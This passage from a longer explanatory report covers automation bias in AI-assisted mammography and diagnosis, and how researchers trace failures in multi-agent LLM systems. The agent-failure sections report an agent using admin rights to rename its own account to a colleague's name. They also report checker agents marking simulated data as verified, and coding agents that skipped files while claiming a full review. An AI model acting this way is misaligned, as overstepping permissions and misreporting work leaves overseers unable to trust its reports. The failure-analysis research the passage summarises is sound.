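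sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Epocrates reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and that specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates. Together, these figures imply the approximate numbers of cancers in the table.

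| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening (approximate) | 340 | 260 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (approximate) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped some women, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the larger and more aggressive kinds, which is a good sign, but it will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

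The AI must have missed some cancers, and radiologists may well have missed some of those because the AI had not marked them. The trial does not show how often this happened, but its result includes any such failures. The group with AI still did better than a demanding standard, two trained readers per mammogram.

This is compatible with the 32-point drop in the eye-tracking study. If an AI tool misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points, their sensitivity across all cancers falls by 3.2 points. Readers would find more cancers overall if the tool raised their sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. Even so, the women whose cancers the tool misses would be worse off.

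### Warnings, training and the order of reading

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by telling staff to be careful. Everett and colleagues reminded all participants that the system could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it. In the group that answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Some doctors therefore gave up better answers despite the warning. The warning may have prevented other mistakes, but the trial could not detect this because every participant received it.

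The doctors in Pakistan lost 14 points even though they had taken a 20-hour training course, so the course was not enough to protect them. Without a comparison group of untrained doctors, it is impossible to tell how much the course reduced the loss.

The only remedy these experiments tested directly was having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that they think for themselves. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

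Part of the reason may be that the AI also followed the doctor. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor answered first, but in only 3% when the AI did. This happened even though the system had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own list. A second opinion that copies the first is little use as a check, and a hospital could avoid this by hiding the doctor's answers from the model until it has finished.

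These results do not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The system in this trial was usually better than the doctors, so following it tended to help. If errors had been planted in its output, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing that output might have done better. The trial also had only enough participants to detect a fairly large difference, of about 10 points.

The design of the tool may matter more than whether doctors use it first or second. An earlier trial with the same written cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of the chatbot, although the models in the two trials did about equally well on their own. The custom version in the later trial listed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to this design. They may be right, but 32% of the doctors in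 the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Doctors who saw the AI second also got another look at each case, which could have improved their answers a little by itself.

The benefit of explanations is harder to judge. Dratsch suggested showing how likely the AI thinks each answer is and teaching users how it reasons, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, but the mammography experiment tested neither. An explanation can give a doctor something to check. One of the American doctors compared the AI's statement that a patient had a fever with the recorded temperature of 99.6°F and corrected the error. But when a tool overlooks a tumour, it displays no mark, so the doctor has no score or explanation to question.

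Changing the tool may be a better way to address missed tumours than changing its users. Taib and colleagues recommend that makers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But they also warn against increasing the number of marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, a difference that adds up in a programme that screens thousands of women. The tool would therefore have to become better at telling cancers from harmless areas, rather than just mark more areas.

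### From planted errors to errors in practice

The number of AI mistakes that people act on depends on two things:

accepted errors per use = P(AI is wrong) × P(person accepts it, given that it is wrong)

These experiments mainly measure the second factor. The researchers set the first themselves, usually high enough that a small number of participants would see enough errors. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and for half the cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed group. In the eye-tracking study, the tool was wrong in 28 of 60 cases.

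The average harm would probably be much smaller if the AI made fewer errors. If the model in the Pakistani trial had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 50%, and each error had done the same damage, the doctors would have lost 1.4 points instead of 14. Gommers similarly argues in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that the risk from wrong advice is fairly low because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

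But people may respond differently to rare errors than to common ones. Dratsch and colleagues first showed readers ten correct suggestions to build trust, whereas a radiologist at work might see hundreds in a row and stop checking. Cancer was also present in 40 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study, compared with fewer than 1% of the women in the Swedish trial. Readers who expect cancer in most images probably search harder than those who rarely see it. People may therefore accept a larger share of errors in practice than in an experiment.

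Planted errors can also differ from a model's own. A researcher may plant a mistake in an easy case, where a careful doctor should notice it, while a model tends to fail on difficult cases, which the doctor may find difficult too. The eye-tracking study partly avoids this problem by using mistakes its tool actually made, but the researchers still chose which ones to include.

The tasks also leave out parts of the real work. Everett's written cases already contained the history, examination and test results, so the doctors had little chance to make an input error. In the Oxford study, people earned £2.25 for describing symptoms they did not have. Someone with real gallstones would be more likely to mention where it hurts, but might also be frightened, in a hurry or unable to describe the pain as clearly as the written scenario did.

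Serious failures may be too rare to appear in studies of real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. No safety stops in 98 conversations is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and patients at home have no doctor watching the conversation.

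## Tracing where errors enter in AI agents

When an AI agent makes a mistake that researchers did not plant, they can often find where in a long task it began by reading the agent's *trace*, the full log of the run. A news report usually gives only the outcome, but a trace contains the instructions, what the model wrote at each step, every call to a tool such as a web browser, what the tool returned, and any messages between agents.

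In a November 2026 study of failed runs, most failures began early, with a bad decision or an invented fact in the model's output. But researchers have prevented some failures by changing the instructions or the way agents work together, without changing the model. It is therefore often unclear whether the model or the system around it caused a failure.

### A run that went wrong early

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server.

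The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page instead of looking Alex up in the directory, and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 of its 98 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied, no server running and the account still under the wrong name.

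The trace of this run shows that nobody had asked Alex anything, that the trouble began within the first 17 turns, and that the agent twice received information that could have revealed the mistake. Someone who saw only the end of the run might think Alex was slow to answer. A better model might have found the right person. A rule that made the agent recheck its assumptions after ten turns without a reply might also have saved the task. That rule would not have protected the renamed account, but tighter permissions would have.

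### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used scheme for sorting failures in systems where several agents share a task. In one such system, ChatDev, agents play the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester of a software company. Six experts read 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and the team settled on 14 kinds of failure. The team then used a language model to check 1,642 traces from seven systems for these failures.

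| Group | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating completed steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting at odds with its own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking of results | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

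These figures, which Cemri and colleagues call the prevalence of each failure, must be shares of all the labels rather than of the traces, because they add up to 100% even though one trace can contain several failures. They also depend on the traces collected. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 42%, 37% and 21% for the same groups, from a set of more than 200 traces.

An agent withholding information from another agent, which is close to a failed handoff, accounts for only 0.85% of the labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly lists poor information sharing among its rarest labels in 3,211 failed runs. Handoffs may fail more often when agents have less information in common. The MAST systems mostly gave their agents a common workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes additional problems when each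 agent keeps its own private information, such as agents not finding out that another agent could do the job.

Three experts applied the MAST labels very consistently (κ = 0.88), but only after refining the definitions over rounds of discussion. The language model agreed with the experts less closely (κ = 0.77) and found 77% of the failures they had marked.

### Changing the instructions or the structure

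Cemri and colleagues also tested whether they could fix failures without changing the model. They gave the agents clearer instructions and, separately, changed how the team of agents was structured.

In ChatDev, one agent had been ending discussions before its superior was satisfied. The new instructions let only superiors end a discussion and told the tester to look for unusual cases. The new structure sent programs back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved them, up to a fixed limit. In AG2, which solved school maths problems, the new instructions added a checking step, and the new structure split the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier.

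| System and task | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, standard coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, could be due to chance, because it corresponds to 13 successes instead of 8 on 32 programs. The gains from new instructions in AG2 are smaller but more reliable, because the researchers repeated those tests six times on 200 problems. The new structure in AG2 clearly helped GPT-4o but made no significant difference for GPT-4, so the value of a redesign can depend on the model.

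### Where 95 failed runs began

MAST labels mostly describe what a failure looks like, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to find where it began. They had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from start to finish and record the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. This is the "first departure" rule described earlier.

| How the failure began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
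| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped information | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its connection | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

Wrong decisions, inventions and misreadings account for 75 of the 95 runs (79%), so most of these failures began in the model's own output. This is nearly the reverse of what the laboratory audits found, but the runs did not include most of the stages where laboratories make mistakes. No people took part, so nobody could photograph the wrong patient, misunderstand a correct answer or forget to pass on a warning. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so they reflect older models.

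The median failure began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before a failure surfaced was 67% of the run's length. In the meantime, other steps built on the error. For example, an agent might put a wrong assumption in the plan and send it in a message to another agent, which then used it to decide what to search for.

In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, an agent assigned to check the results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

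Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and a run will probably succeed if the agent notices an error and corrects it. These figures therefore don't show that agents usually ignore such evidence. Studying only failures also helps to explain why they found no case in which a response fully removed the error.

The 95 runs also show that a MAST label is a poor guide to the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a faulty handoff, four with a misreading and two with a defective task description. A stricter checker might have caught the error in each case, but it would have needed to check different things for each kind of error.

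### How well coders agree on the origin

Wang and colleagues did not have people independently label the same error origins, so the reliability of their table is uncertain. They compared their labels for 88 of the runs with those from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which three experts had marked the decisive mistake. The two labels were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Some disagreement is expected because the decisive mistake can come later than the first one.

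People also find it hard to trace where errors enter. Before discussing their answers, coders in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) agreed fairly well on which agent was responsible (α = 0.72) but less well on the step where the failure began (α = 0.64, which is conventionally too low even for tentative conclusions). In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three coders independently chose the same point of failure in 74% of 536 cases. Traces contain far more evidence than news reports, but interpreting them still takes judgement.

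### Checking agents' work

Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker with access to the evidence the agents had not used could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error. These are opinions based on the traces, since nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place.

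An AI checker may also do its job badly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

Human review can be expensive, and systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chatrath and colleagues of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. One possible explanation is that some systems give better signs of which answers need checking.

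### Failures in the software around the model

Wang and colleagues also found a failure that the experts' labels had hidden. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25 failures, most often the one that browsed the web.

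That agent may well have made a mistake earlier in the run, but a developer who improved only the web browsing would still have had a system that could crash and make up an answer. This finding is also more certain than the table of origins, because a simple text search of the traces was enough to confirm it.

Software problems are much more prominent when people run a model on their own computers. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the 705 failures of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models mentioned earlier, which users had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing website, before late April 2025. The researchers attributed 45.7% to the environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory, and another 25.4% to the user's settings. For example, one user tried to run a model on a single graphics chip using files prepared for two.

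Pairs of coders agreed almost perfectly on these causes (κ above 0.92), probably in part because 61% of the failures were crashes, which tend to leave an error message. Crashes were also more likely to enter the sample because Yu and colleagues searched for words such as "error", "crash" and "fail", and because someone who receives a believable wrong answer has little reason to file a bug report.

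The 45.7% therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to get a model to run at all, rather than how often software makes AI answers wrong. A company that sells access to a model does most of this work for its customers, so many of the same faults would count as faults in the served model.

### How one error spreads among agents

A trace can also show how an error passes from one agent to another. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's instructions in each of six multi-agent systems, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the systems, every agent eventually did, even in some that included a reviewer.

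Their model of this process treats each message from a misled agent as a separate chance to mislead the next one. If each message succeeds with probability β, and an agent hears from k misled colleagues, then:

P(agent adopts the error) = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Xie and colleagues tracked a meaningless code word through a team of agents that could all read each other's messages. They estimated β, the probability that an agent picks up the word from one teammate, at 37%. An agent would pick it up from four teammates 84% of the time.

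How far an error spread also depended heavily on where it started. In two systems where a supervisor directs several workers, an error planted with the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other.

The notice probably spread so easily because it was in the agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to trust. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom affected the final result, although it did 47% of the time in one combination of system and task. They also argue that errors become harder to correct later on, but they measure only how much misleading text was produced before the correction. That amount is bound to grow with time, so it doesn't show whether late corrections work less well.

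More connections between agents can help as well as harm. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with faulty messages in which teams without a hierarchy completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. The extra connections let correct information reach agents by another route.

### Was it the model or the design?

Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not fix every failure in MAST. They compare teams of agents to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. The obvious test is to put a stronger model into the same system. If a failure then disappears, it seems odd to call it a design failure.

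Some of their own results support this objection. In a system called MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the design was the same. They also ran two smaller models in two systems, 100 times per combination. The table gives the number of runs in which agents did not recognise that the task was finished, which MAST counts as a system design failure.

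| Model | In ChatDev | In MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (7 billion weights) | 97 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion weights) | 94 | 3 |

With Qwen, switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT reduces these failures from 94 to 3, so a developer who made that change could blame ChatDev's design. Another developer, already using MetaGPT, could blame the model after replacing CodeLlama with Qwen and seeing the failures fall from 76 to 3. Both would be right about what their change prevented, but someone using CodeLlama in ChatDev would benefit far more from making both changes than from making either alone.

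Swapping the model is therefore a version of the "but for" test, and it has the same weakness as in Mata's case, where more than one change could have prevented the harm. A developer who varies only the model or only the design will tend to attribute failures to whichever one they varied. Testing several models in several designs, as in the table, at least shows when the model and the design interact.

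Results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect checking appeared in 94% of failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B but 66% with Gemini-3-Flash, which suggests that the choice of model matters. It also appeared in 50% and 14% of their successful runs, respectively, so finding it in a failed run does not always explain the failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models fail in characteristic ways, but that the structure of the system also affects the pattern of failures.

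*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that trained three small models to collaborate and classified their failures using the MAST definitions. After training, coordination failures occurred in 62.0% of conversations, down from 67.8%, while system design failures stayed at 88%. This only weakly supports the view that training cannot repair a bad design, because the training was meant to improve how agents share information. There was little reason to expect it to prevent design failures such as repeating steps or missing the end of a task.

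Another way to separate model failures from failures elsewhere in the system is to check whether the model had the information it needed. Wang and colleagues classed 40 failures as wrong decisions despite adequate information. A stronger model could plausibly have avoided those. When the information is missing, even a very capable model may have to guess.

If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, tests similar situations, in which a request is still in progress or arrives twice. Leading models duplicated the action in 56% to 74% of cases. Attaching a unique key to every request let the receiving system recognise repeats, which cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. A more careful model might check the account before paying again, but only if the system gives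 it a way to do so.
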